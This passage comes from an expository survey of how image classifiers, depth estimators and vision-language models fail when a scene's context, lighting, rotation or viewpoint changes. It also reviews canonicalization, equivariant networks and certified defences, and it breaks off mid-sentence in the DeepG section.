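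Madan and colleagues tried a similar idea only on their lists of numbers, not on pictures, and got no benefit. They added 20,000 examples found by the search to 100,000 ordinary ones, each with 100 numbers, and trained again. The search still found an error near every example. One difference is that they added the examples once, while the orange experiment replaced its adversarial pictures in every pass through the data, so the network kept training on new ones aimed at its current weaknesses. The oranges' range of shading was also easier to cover. A matt object blurs the light so strongly that a few coefficients per colour determine most of its shading, so 100 pictures, renewed over 150 passes, can cover much of the range.

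## Objects in the wrong place or at the wrong size

An adversary can change the scene around an object without changing the object or its lighting. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* explains that people look for a pen on a desk before the floor, and expect things to look large when near and small when far away. A classifier's default prior can cover the same regularities, including an object's usual background, its usual support, such as a table or the ground, its size compared with its neighbours, and its height in the picture.

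An image's background can outweigh the object itself in a classifier's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that birds and insects are equally common, and an object's own pixels favour "bird" by 4 to 1. If close-ups of leaves are ten times as common behind insects as behind birds, a leafy background changes the odds to 2.5 to 1 for "insect".

Training does little to make a network distinguish an object from its surroundings, because the label applies to the whole picture. In an example from *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, a network trained on kitchen scenes that always contain a microwave oven may learn the kitchen as part of the oven. People often see an object move against a still background, so they can learn which parts of the scene belong to it.

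### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much ImageNet classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures in each. They used a program called GrabCut to trace each object's outline, then pasted the object onto another background. To remove an object from its background, they covered its bounding box with repeated strips of the surrounding picture.

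The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two ResNet-50 networks. One was trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine classes. Random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

| Test picture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
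| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The second row controls for the damage done by cutting and pasting itself, such as rough edges. The mismatched background accounts for the difference between the second and third rows, which is 6 points for the first network and 14 for the second. For the ImageNet network, pasting lowered accuracy more than the mismatch did.

It isn't clear why the ImageNet network depended less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tried training on finer labels, which reduced the gap by about 2 points, and on more pictures of the same classes, which barely changed it. Adversarial training against pixel perturbations didn't help.

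They also estimated how often a network needs the background. A network trained on the smaller version of the nine-class set classified about 35 percent of the test photographs correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object had a random background. Only about 3 percent of the photographs had an original background that misled a network otherwise able to recognise the object, so relying on backgrounds is a good strategy for ordinary photographs.

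The 35 percent figure overstates the need for a background, because the comparison pictures had misleading backgrounds and pasted edges. Even moving an object onto a background from another picture of the same class lowered this network's accuracy from 86 to 74 percent. A random background did more harm than removing the background, lowering accuracy to 54 percent, compared with 63 percent on plain black.

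### Choosing the most misleading background

An adversary would try many backgrounds and keep one that causes a mistake. Xiao and colleagues did this and found that 87.5 percent of the objects had at least one background that made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. Worst-case accuracy was therefore at most 12.5 percent, compared with about 76 percent for random backgrounds.

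Some backgrounds caused errors on many objects. The most effective one from the insect pictures made the nine-class network classify 52 percent of non-insect objects as insects. An adversary with such a background wouldn't need to run a new search for every object. Most insect backgrounds were much less effective, which is why random swaps cause far fewer errors than chosen ones.

Xiao and colleagues argue that people rely less on backgrounds than classifiers do, since most ImageNet photographs show an object that a person can recognise. That is plausible for a large, clear object on a strange background, but they didn't show people the pictures with pasted objects.

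### Newer and larger networks

More accurate classifiers extract more information from backgrounds but are less easily misled by them. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, mismatched backgrounds lowered accuracy by 14 points for the least accurate ImageNet network and 8 points for the most accurate. ResNet-50 was an exception to the trend, losing only 6 points despite being in the middle of the accuracy range.

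Newer networks still have the problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They pasted objects from up to 918 classes into 1,137 backgrounds taken from ImageNet photographs. The classes ranged from close relatives of the original object to unrelated things.

To measure how related two classes are, they used the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of weights for each class. Classes that the network treats as similar tend to have similar lists. With u_i for the list of class i, the distance between classes i and j is:

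D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models as the distance between the object and the background's original class grew. The total drop was 9 to 19 points, and CLIP's training on text did not prevent it. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the models had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of nine.

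The steady decline partly depends on how the researchers defined distance. When they used WordNet's categories or CLIP's text features instead, the accuracy curves had different shapes. Accuracy mostly fell as the mismatch grew with natural scenes, but it rose with some backgrounds, more often rooms and other human surroundings.

Six representative models still named the object correctly 13.3 percent of the time on average after the researchers removed it, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from how the researchers filled the hole. They used an image-generating network under human supervision. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such networks because one might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

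This is all average-case evidence. Bersch and colleagues drew objects from across the range of distances and didn't search for the most harmful combination, so their results don't show whether the 87.5 percent figure would be much lower for current models.

### People and networks in odd scenes

People also do worse when a scene breaks the usual rules. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this in a virtual home, where they could break one rule at a time more easily than in photographs. Their 15,773 test pictures show objects from 36 classes. They lifted an object 25 centimetres into the air to violate gravity, and put it somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom, to violate co-occurrence. To violate size, they enlarged it to two, three or four times its normal size and left everything else unchanged.

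People first saw a box marking where the object would appear, then saw the picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a word for the object. Each kind of violation lowered their accuracy, especially for small objects. A small floating object was slightly harder to name than the same object on a plain grey background, and one that was both floating and in an unlikely place was much harder. Enlarging an object also made it harder to name, although larger objects are normally easier.

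Bomatter and colleagues compared people with several networks, including their own, CRTNet, which processes a close-up of the object and the whole scene separately before combining them. Across the conditions, CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. This is weak evidence that it uses context the way people do, because a version that classified the object from the close-up alone had the same correlation.

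The researchers also used a collection of photographs with objects pasted into them. The table gives percent accuracy for the smallest objects, which were up to 1 degree across in a person's field of view, and the largest, which were 7 to 9 degrees across. A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. DenseNet, an ordinary convolutional network, received only the object and a few pixels around it.

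| Surroundings | People, small | People, large | CRTNet, small | CRTNet, large | DenseNet, small | DenseNet, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 56.0 | 88.7 | 50.2 | 92.9 | 13.1 | 74.9 |
| Another suitable scene | 18.8 | 70.7 | 43.9 | 87.7 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Almost none | 10.1 | 77.4 | 17.4 | 83.0 | 12.5 | 74.9 |
| Unsuitable scene | 5.9 | 59.0 | 10.6 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 63.5 |

For large objects, people scored 18 points lower in an unsuitable scene than with almost no surroundings, and CRTNet scored 17 points lower. People did not have the advantage here that they had with unusual poses. This may be partly because people could type any word, while the networks chose from a fixed list. Viewing time may also matter, as it did for unusual poses.

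Many of the small objects in unsuitable scenes wouldn't count as adversarial inputs, because people named only 6 percent of them. To fool a network but not a person, an adversary has to use an object large and clear enough for people to recognise without relying on its surroundings.

### Giant objects that people miss

In one kind of search, people's expectations about object size cause errors that networks avoid. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, gave 60 people the name of an object, such as a toothbrush, and one second to decide whether it was in a computer-rendered scene. In a third of the scenes that contained the object, it was three to four times too large for its surroundings.

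The researchers measured performance with the detectability index d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often people reported an object that was there, and the false-alarm rate is how often they reported one that wasn't. The function z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. The score is the difference between the two positions, so someone who guesses scores zero. People scored 2.09 for normal-sized objects and 1.68 for giant ones.

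Even when people looked at or close to the object, they missed 24 percent of the giant objects and 12 percent of the normal ones, so they weren't simply looking in the wrong place. When the researchers enlarged the whole scene, so that the object was just as big but matched its surroundings, people found it almost every time, so large size alone didn't cause the misses. The extra misses remained when the researchers counted only the 30 objects, out of 42, that most people could name in isolation.

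Three object detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, were no less confident about giant objects than about normal-sized ones. The comparison used only 43 scenes, and the detectors date from 2017 or earlier. Insensitivity to size also led Faster R-CNN to give a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near somebody's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. People who viewed the scenes for one second rarely made such mistakes.

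Eckstein and colleagues therefore regard the human misses as a by-product of a useful strategy. If only one in a thousand phone-shaped things of that size is really a phone, ignoring them all causes one miss and prevents 999 false alarms. People can also adjust, since they missed fewer giant objects in the last of five blocks of trials. Welbourne, Jonnalagadda and colleagues used brain imaging to link this sensitivity to relative size with areas involved in processing scenes and directing attention (*The transverse occipital sulcus and intraparietal sulcus show neural selectivity*, 2021).

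Enlarging an object lowered CRTNet's accuracy but not the detectors'. CRTNet takes the whole scene as a second input, so it can learn how large objects usually are in a scene. According to Eckstein and colleagues, typical detectors of the time didn't compare a candidate's size with the sizes of the objects around it. Whether a network makes the same mistake as people or the opposite one therefore seems to depend on how much it uses the scene.

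### Height in the picture as a measure of distance

An object's vertical position in a picture is also a clue to its distance. On flat ground, the further away a car is, the closer its wheels appear to the horizon. *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested whether networks that estimate distance from one photograph use this clue. Because these networks are not classifiers, their errors are wrong distances rather than wrong labels.

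They tested four networks trained on pictures from a camera fixed to a car. Such a network could work out distance in two ways. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels. If an obstacle has a real height H and is h pixels tall in the picture, its distance is:

Z = f · H / h

This requires knowing how tall the obstacle really is. The other way uses the point where the obstacle touches the ground. If the camera is at height Y and that point is d pixels below the horizon, the distance is:

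Z = f · Y / d

With a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a focal length of 700 pixels, an obstacle that meets the road 50 pixels below the horizon is 700 × 1.5 / 50 = 21 metres away. An obstacle that meets the road 35 pixels below the horizon is 30 metres away.

To find out which method the networks used, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street scenes and changed either their size or their vertical position. Changing only the position changed the estimated distance roughly as the second formula predicts, but changing only the size did not affect any of the four networks' estimates. A later blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, reproduced the results for one of the networks, MonoDepth.

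The second formula fails when an object isn't resting on the ground. Suppose an obstacle is 21 metres away and its lower edge is 45 centimetres above the road. That edge is 1.05 metres below the camera, so it appears 700 × 1.05 / 21 = 35 pixels below the horizon. A network that treats that edge as touching the road would estimate the obstacle's distance as 30 metres, which is 9 metres too far. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted triangles into a street scene, MonoDepth's distance estimates seemed to follow each triangle's lowest point.

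Tilting the camera can cause a similar error. Tipping it down by 1 degree moves everything in the picture, including the horizon, up by about 12 pixels. A network that assumed a fixed horizon would estimate the distance to the obstacle as about 28 metres instead of 21. The four networks detected tilts but underestimated them. In ordinary driving pictures, MonoDepth's estimated horizon moved only about 0.6 pixels for each pixel the real horizon moved.

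MonoDepth also needed a clear edge where an object met the ground. It treated a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road as flat road surface, but detected both after van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow underneath. Nearly every car in the training pictures has such a shadow.

### Vision-language models and conflicting depth cues

Recent vision-language models also confuse height in the picture with distance. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven models which of two objects was closer to the camera. They used rendered scenes where they could set an object's distance, apparent size and height in the picture separately, as well as indoor photographs with distances measured by a sensor.

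In the photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3 percent of pairs with a clear height difference, and the larger object was closer in 58.1 percent of pairs with a clear size difference. Both rules are useful on average, and a model could learn either from ordinary pictures.

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models. Guessing would score 50.

| | Rendered, both cues correct | Rendered, size misleading | Rendered, height misleading | Photographs, height misleading |
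|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 46.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 52.8 |

LLaVA-OneVision scored 7.4 percent, far below chance, because it nearly always chose the object lower in the picture, even though that object was further away. Unlike the four depth networks, these models also relied on apparent size. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Qwen3-VL-32B did much worse than the 8B version when size was misleading. The models made errors less often on photographs, where the cues conflict less strongly.

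The models' internal features held more accurate information than their answers did. Zou and Marttinen trained a linear probe to read the order of the two objects from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal features. In the rendered scenes where height was misleading, the probe was right 99 percent of the time, and the model's answers 42.8 percent. Some models had a similar problem with sideways photographs.

### Defences and their cost

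Training on swapped backgrounds stops a network from relying on them, but it also lowers accuracy on original photographs. Xiao and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on original photographs and another on the same objects with random backgrounds. The second network was more accurate on random backgrounds (71.5 percent versus 53.6) but less accurate on original photographs (73.2 percent versus 86.0). On a mix of only these two kinds of picture, it would make fewer mistakes than the first network only if more than about 42 percent had random backgrounds.

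Most of that drop in accuracy seems to come from the pasting. A third network was also trained on pasted pictures, but each background came from the object's own class, so the network could still learn from backgrounds. It scored 75.0 percent on original photographs, less than 2 points better than the network trained on random backgrounds. A cleaner way of swapping backgrounds might therefore lower accuracy by much less than 13 points.

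A system that ignored all context would be harder to mislead with a strange background, but it could do much worse on small or blurred objects, and would often fail to recognise a distant object on an ordinary street. In Bomatter and colleagues' pasted photographs, people named 56 percent of the smallest objects shown in their original scenes, but only 10 percent of those shown with almost no surroundings. DenseNet, which couldn't see the scene, scored about 13 percent in both cases.

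Bomatter and colleagues tried to keep the benefit by letting CRTNet decide how much to rely on the scene. It makes one prediction from the object alone, y_t, and another from the object and its surroundings, y_tc. It also estimates its confidence in the first, p, and combines them:

y = p · y_t + (1 − p) · y_tc

Suppose the object alone gives "mug" a probability of 0.7, but a strange scene lowers it to 0.2. If p is 0.9, the final probability is 0.65. If the object is small and blurred and p is only 0.3, the final probability is 0.35 because the scene has much more influence. The method was only a partial defence, since CRTNet still lost 17 points in unsuitable scenes even for the largest objects.

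Another approach is to recover evidence that the network has detected but not used. A vision transformer combines information from a picture's patches into one answer. Bersch and colleagues found that in some errors by the transformer ViT-B/16, many patches still indicated the correct object. Using the patches to re-rank the possible labels raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but they measured this gain on the pictures they had used to develop the method. In most of the additional errors on unrelated backgrounds, few patches indicated the object, so the method had little evidence to recover.

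For distance judgements, Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal that their probe had found. They take the average features of the two objects, c_A and c_B, and measure the difference between them along the probe's direction, v:

z = v · (c_A − c_B)

If z is positive, the features indicate that A is closer, so the program moves A's features further along v and B's features the opposite way. If z is negative, it does the reverse. In the rendered scenes, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8 to 71.4 percent when height was misleading, and from 50.2 to 90.8 percent when size was misleading.

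The gains were smaller on photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 75.0 to 80.6 percent when height was misleading, but lost about a point when the cues were correct. Gemma-4-31B dropped from 52.8 to 47.2 percent when height was misleading and from 86.9 to 78.0 percent when the cues were correct. The method also requires access to the model's internal features and an outline of each object, so someone who can only send pictures to a commercial service can't use it.

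## Turning the image back and building in symmetry

A program can change the picture a classifier receives, rather than what the classifier learns, for example by turning an upside-down photograph upright. Researchers call this canonicalization, because it brings every input to a standard form. The orientation classifiers that correct sideways photographs do this only for rotation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, FoCAL, which also handles viewpoint and colour without training a new network for each kind of change.

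### How FoCAL chooses a version

FoCAL generates several transformed versions of a picture, scores how typical each one looks, and passes the most typical one to the classifier. For rotation it makes eight versions, 45 degrees apart. For viewpoint it uses TRELLIS, a generator that builds a 3D model from a single photograph, and renders that model from 60 directions.

The score is called the energy, E, and is lower for more typical pictures. With T for the set of transformations, x for the picture and f for the classifier:

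t* = the t in T with the lowest E(t(x)), and the label is f(t*(x))

Ideally, E would be −log p(x), where p(x) is how common such a picture is among natural images. Nobody can calculate that, so FoCAL approximates it with two pretrained models:

E(x) = γ₁ [α · mean_c s_c(x) − β · max_c s_c(x)] + γ₂ · average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_k)‖²

The first part uses CLIP. Here s_c(x) is the similarity between the picture and the written label c. For classification, α is 1 and β is 0.5, so the score is the average similarity minus half the highest. In an invented example with three labels, an upright picture with similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.11 scores 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. The same picture on its side, with similarities of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.19, scores 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09. The upright version wins because one label stands out, which gives it the lower score.

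The second part is the kind of prediction error Fukiage used in the experiment on inconsistent lighting, measured here with the image generator Stable Diffusion. ε is the noise added to the picture, x_k is the noisy picture, and ε̂(x_k) is the generator's estimate of the noise. In a test of identifying a picture's orientation, CLIP alone chose the correct rotation 69 percent of the time, Stable Diffusion alone 83 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

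The program chooses the same version whichever way the picture is turned. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees only changes the order in which the program generates the eight versions, so the same one still has the lowest energy. The argument comes from earlier work by Kaba and colleagues, and it holds for any energy function and any classifier, as long as the transformations are reversible. A change of viewpoint isn't reversible, because it hides part of the object, so in that case the result is only approximate. Singhal and colleagues also point out that the classifier can give the same wrong answer for every transformed version of a picture.

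Trying every version is practical for eight rotations but not for a continuous range of colours. For colour and contrast, FoCAL uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth statistical model to the energies measured so far and then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. This took 35 evaluations per picture for colour and 12 for contrast.

The computing cost is roughly:

N × (cost of transforming + cost of scoring + cost of classifying)

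N is the number of versions. With eight rotations and five noise levels for Stable Diffusion, this comes to about 56 times the computation of running CLIP once. For the ImageNet tests, the researchers left out Stable Diffusion, which reduced this to about eight times, or half a second per picture. A change of viewpoint took about 13 seconds, nearly half of it to build the 3D model.

### Results on rotated photographs

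The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet for upright photographs and for photographs rotated to one of the eight angles at random. PRLC is a trained canonicalizer. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if the correct angle were always known.

| Network and photographs | No correction | PRLC | FoCAL | Known angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, upright | 73.3 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 73.3 |
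| ResNet-50, turned | 49.0 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| ViT, upright | 79.4 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| ViT, turned | 58.8 | 60.5 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| CLIP, upright | 77.1 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| CLIP, turned | 67.0 | 69.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

FoCAL recovered 13 points of accuracy for ResNet-50 on rotated photographs but lost 9 on upright ones, because it sometimes rotated them. In a mix of upright and randomly rotated photographs, FoCAL raises ResNet-50's overall accuracy only when more than about 40 percent are randomly rotated. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22 percent. Orientation classifiers can also rotate upright photographs by mistake, though their error rate on these was lower.

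A quick check could avoid some of this loss. Singhal and colleagues could tell upright pictures from turned ones 95 percent of the time by comparing each picture's energy with that of its two quarter-turned copies. A system could then run the full search only on pictures that fail the check.

PRLC's ImageNet scores are a poor guide to trained methods in general, because its developers had trained its canonicalizers on much smaller datasets. PRLC and FoCAL scored closer together on the datasets PRLC was built for. On rotated CIFAR-100 images, a vision transformer scored 78.4 percent when trained on rotated copies, 82.2 with PRLC and 84.4 with FoCAL. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, FoCAL led PRLC by only half a point. In a separate test with a smaller network, FoCAL scored 72.1 percent and ordinary training on rotated copies scored 72.0, so FoCAL's main advantage there is that it works with an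 already trained network.

FoCAL also uses some training data. The researchers tuned the weights in its energy function on small labelled sets, choosing the combination with the highest accuracy.

### Results for viewpoint and colour

To test changes in viewpoint, Singhal and colleagues rendered each of 14,789 objects from 36 directions and ranked the views by the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. On the lowest-ranked view of each object, FoCAL raised accuracy from 12 to 62 percent.

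Most of that gain doesn't depend on the energy function. A single random view from TRELLIS, with no scoring, gave 56 percent. The researchers had picked the worst views because the classifier failed on them, so almost any other view was likely to be better. Scoring helped more across views of varying difficulty, where FoCAL averaged 79.5 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for a random view.

The test on real video has the same problem. The researchers took a frame from each video where the classifier gave the right label a probability below 0.3. Its accuracy on those frames was 5.7 percent, and FoCAL raised it to 49.5 percent. But turning the frame by a random angle raised accuracy to 38.8 percent, and always using the same TRELLIS view raised it to 45.9 percent.

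The researchers chose the worst views to defeat the classifier without FoCAL, so the 62 percent accuracy on those views isn't FoCAL's worst-case accuracy. An adversary who knew about FoCAL would look for views that defeat the classifier and FoCAL together.

The lighting tests cover only changes that apply uniformly to the whole picture. One change multiplies the red, green and blue values by different factors, as a tinted lamp would, and the other raises every pixel value to a power, which changes the contrast. FoCAL improved CLIP's accuracy by an average of 9.9 points for colour and 4.1 for contrast. Specialised programs correct colour far better. On a standard test of estimating the colour of the light, a trained method had a median error of 1.3 degrees, compared with 6.4 for FoCAL.

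In another test, FoCAL's energy function scored the daytime version as more typical in 91 percent of 2,000 pairs of rendered street scenes, each showing the same scene by day and by night. The test didn't measure whether the daytime version improved recognition. None of these tests involved moving a lamp or casting a shadow, so they don't show whether FoCAL would help against the lighting attacks described earlier.

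### When the unusual version is the true one

FoCAL replaces the classifier's default prior with another model's estimate of what a typical picture looks like. This works when someone has rotated a photograph of an ordinary scene, because the typical version is also the correct one. It is less clear what happens when the scene itself is unusual.

A photograph of a truck that has landed on its roof shows the road at the bottom and the truck upside down. Turning the picture over puts the truck upright but the road at the top, so each version has one typical feature and one odd one. A classifier might label either version "truck". The viewpoint method removes the background and can show the truck on its wheels, which makes the truck easier to label but hides the evidence that it overturned. A driving system that needs to know the truck has overturned would have to keep the original picture as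 well.

Some pictures, such as a tabletop or a field seen from directly above, have no natural upright orientation. All eight versions should then have nearly the same energy, so the choice between them would depend on small details. The method would still usually choose the same version whichever of the eight it was given, but a small change to the image could switch the choice. This probably does little harm if the classifier was trained on such pictures at every angle.

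The simplest way for an adversary to target the scoring is to use an angle between two of the eight that the search tries. If the adversary turns a photograph by 22.5 degrees, the best available version is still 22.5 degrees from upright. The search therefore leaves the adversary up to 22.5 degrees of rotation either way, most of the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues allowed in their rotation attack. The tests with random rotations don't show this because they used the same eight angles as the search.

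An adversary could also make a wrong version look typical. CLIP's part of the energy rewards a strong match with any label, because the program isn't given the correct one. The adversary could look for a picture that strongly resembles a different object when rotated, or change a picture's pixels until a wrong rotation scores best. CLIP's weights are public, so the adversary could use its gradients to find those changes. When CLIP is also the classifier, a single set of pixel changes might cause errors in both the choice of version and the classification.

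Singhal and colleagues report no tests on overturned objects, pictures with no upright orientation, or inputs designed to fool the energy function.

### Building quarter turns into the network

An engineer can also design a network to treat a picture and its rotated copies alike. A group-equivariant network, which Singhal and colleagues trace to Cohen and Welling's 2016 work, applies each convolutional filter in several orientations as well as at every position.

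Take one filter and its copies turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Let r_k(x) be the response of the copy turned k times, summed over all positions in the picture. If R turns the picture by 90 degrees in the same direction, then:

r_k(Rx) = r_{k−1}(x), with r_{−1} meaning r_3

The four responses stay the same but move along by one place, which makes the features equivariant. In this invented example, the largest response doesn't change:

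| Picture | Filter at 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Turned by 90° | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Pooling over orientations keeps only the largest of the four responses, or their sum. The result is exactly invariant to quarter turns, even before training.

The effect of pooling depends on where in the network it happens. Pooling in an early layer discards the direction of each small part separately, so the network could miss that the eyes in a portrait are upside down while the rest of the face is upright. If the network pools only at the end, the intermediate layers can still compare the directions of different parts, and the network ignores only the orientation of the whole picture.

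The invariance is exact because a quarter turn moves every pixel of a square picture onto another pixel's position. At 45 degrees the program has to blend pixels, so the invariance is only approximate. Subsampling can also break it. If a layer keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 of a row of eight, a half turn moves those responses to positions 8, 6, 4 and 2, which the layer discards. In a row of seven, a half turn maps the kept positions onto one another.

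Exact invariance to quarter turns gives no guarantee for the angles in between, which are the only ones available to an attacker who may turn a picture by at most 30 degrees. Filters at more orientations would help, but Singhal and colleagues note that the approach doesn't extend to changes of viewpoint, since rearranging a photograph's pixels can't show a hidden side of the object.

Nor does built-in symmetry remove the trade-off with pixel robustness that Kamath and colleagues found.

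### What invariance discards

Invariance to rotation causes errors when the correct label depends on orientation. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a network that is exactly invariant to half turns must give both pictures the same label. If every 9 were exactly a turned 6 and all ten digits were equally common, the network would get at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, limiting its overall accuracy to 90 percent. Real handwriting is less extreme, since many people write a 9 with a straight stem and a 6 with a curved one. Arrows on road signs also change meaning when turned.

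In Bayesian terms, invariance forces the four orientations to have equal prior probability. This helps the network recognize an overturned fire truck, because it no longer treats that pose as improbable. With digits, however, the unequal prior was useful, because nearly every digit that looks like an upright 6 is a 6 rather than an upside-down 9.

Canonicalization has the same limit. A 6 and an upside-down 9 produce the same set of rotated versions, so FoCAL would pass the same picture to the classifier for both. An engineer can avoid the problem by limiting the allowed rotations, for instance to 30 degrees either way. An equivariant network can instead skip the final pooling, so that the last layer still receives the orientation and can learn from the training data when it matters. But the network can then also relearn a preference for upright images.

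### Proving that a range of angles is safe

A search for harmful angles gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated range alters the label. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures that are both correctly labeled and certified, gives a lower limit.

Randomized smoothing is one way to get a certificate. The program turns the picture by many random angles, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The method resembles the voting defence that Engstrom and colleagues tried, but it draws the angles from a bell curve, which makes a proof possible. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended the technique from pixel noise to the parameters of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation.

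Let σ be the width of the bell curve, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. In the ideal case, no rotation smaller than R can change the answer:

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 30°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 38 degrees.

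The formula works because an adversary who turns the picture by an angle a only moves the centre of the bell curve by a. Even if the classifier's mistakes lie at the worst possible angles, the leading label has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − a/σ), and the runner-up has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + a/σ). In the example, after a turn of 20 degrees, the leading label has a probability of at least 73 percent and the runner-up at most 27 percent. At 38 degrees, both limits reach 50 percent.

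The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the classifier. It also depends on estimates of p_A and p_B from a limited number of random copies, so it holds with high confidence but not certainty.

### Rotations that don't add up

The proof assumes that two rotations in a row equal one larger rotation, but this isn't true on a pixel grid. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) shows that turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a different image from turning it by 30 degrees once, because the program blends neighbouring pixels each time.

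A row of five pixels shows the same effect with shifts. Moving 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel, averaging neighbours, gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Another half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, while a single whole-pixel shift of the original row gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

An adversary's picture has therefore already been blended once before the defender turns it again. The classifier may treat that picture differently from one turned only once, and the 38-degree figure no longer follows from the formula.

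TSS avoids the problem by proving robustness to small pixel differences at many sampled angles. It rotates the original picture to closely spaced angles across the range. At each angle, it classifies many copies with random pixel noise added and applies the same formula for R. Here σ is the strength of the pixel noise, so R is a distance between images instead of an angle. With σ = 0.25 and the same probabilities as before, R is about 0.32.

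The program then calculates an upper limit, M, on the distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest sampled version. It measures this distance at extra angles between the samples and adds a margin for how much the distance could change between measurements. If M is smaller than R at every sampled angle, no rotation in the range can change the label. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 sampled angles, with 200 extra angles between each neighbouring pair, and calculated M in less than 2 seconds per picture.

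The table gives certified accuracy and accuracy under attacks that search for a harmful setting, both in percent. The last column is for an ordinary classifier without the defence.

| Change | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
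| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet, brightness up to 40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast up to 40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |

On the small datasets, TSS made the classifier much more robust and also gave a proof of its robustness. On ImageNet, it barely improved accuracy under rotation attacks, and under scaling attacks the defended classifier did worse than the ordinary one. The TSS classifier has to work on noisy pictures, which probably lowers its accuracy. For rotation, TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture.

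Robustness to brightness changes is easier to certify. Adding one constant to every pixel and then another is the same as adding their sum once, so the formula applies directly and the certified accuracy almost equals the accuracy under attack.

The attack that brought the undefended classifier down to 18 percent adds or subtracts up to 40 percent of the full brightness range at every pixel, and it chooses the most harmful amount. Dimming a lamp instead multiplies the pixel values, which keeps their proportions, so this result need not contradict the earlier evidence that overall brightness matters little. Neither kind of change covers a shadow or a lamp that moves to one side.

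### Following each pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which certifies the original network without random noise. DeepG computes the range of values each pixel can take as the image rotates.

For a small interval of angles, the program turns the picture to several of them and records the pixel's value at each. It fits one straight line below those values and another above them. The lines might fail between the samples, so it moves them apart by a safety margin based on how fast the pixel can change. If a pixel's value is 0.50 at one angle and can change by at most 0.2 per degree, then within 0.05 degrees it must stay between 0.49 and 0.51. With p(θ) for the pixel's value at angle θ, the result is:

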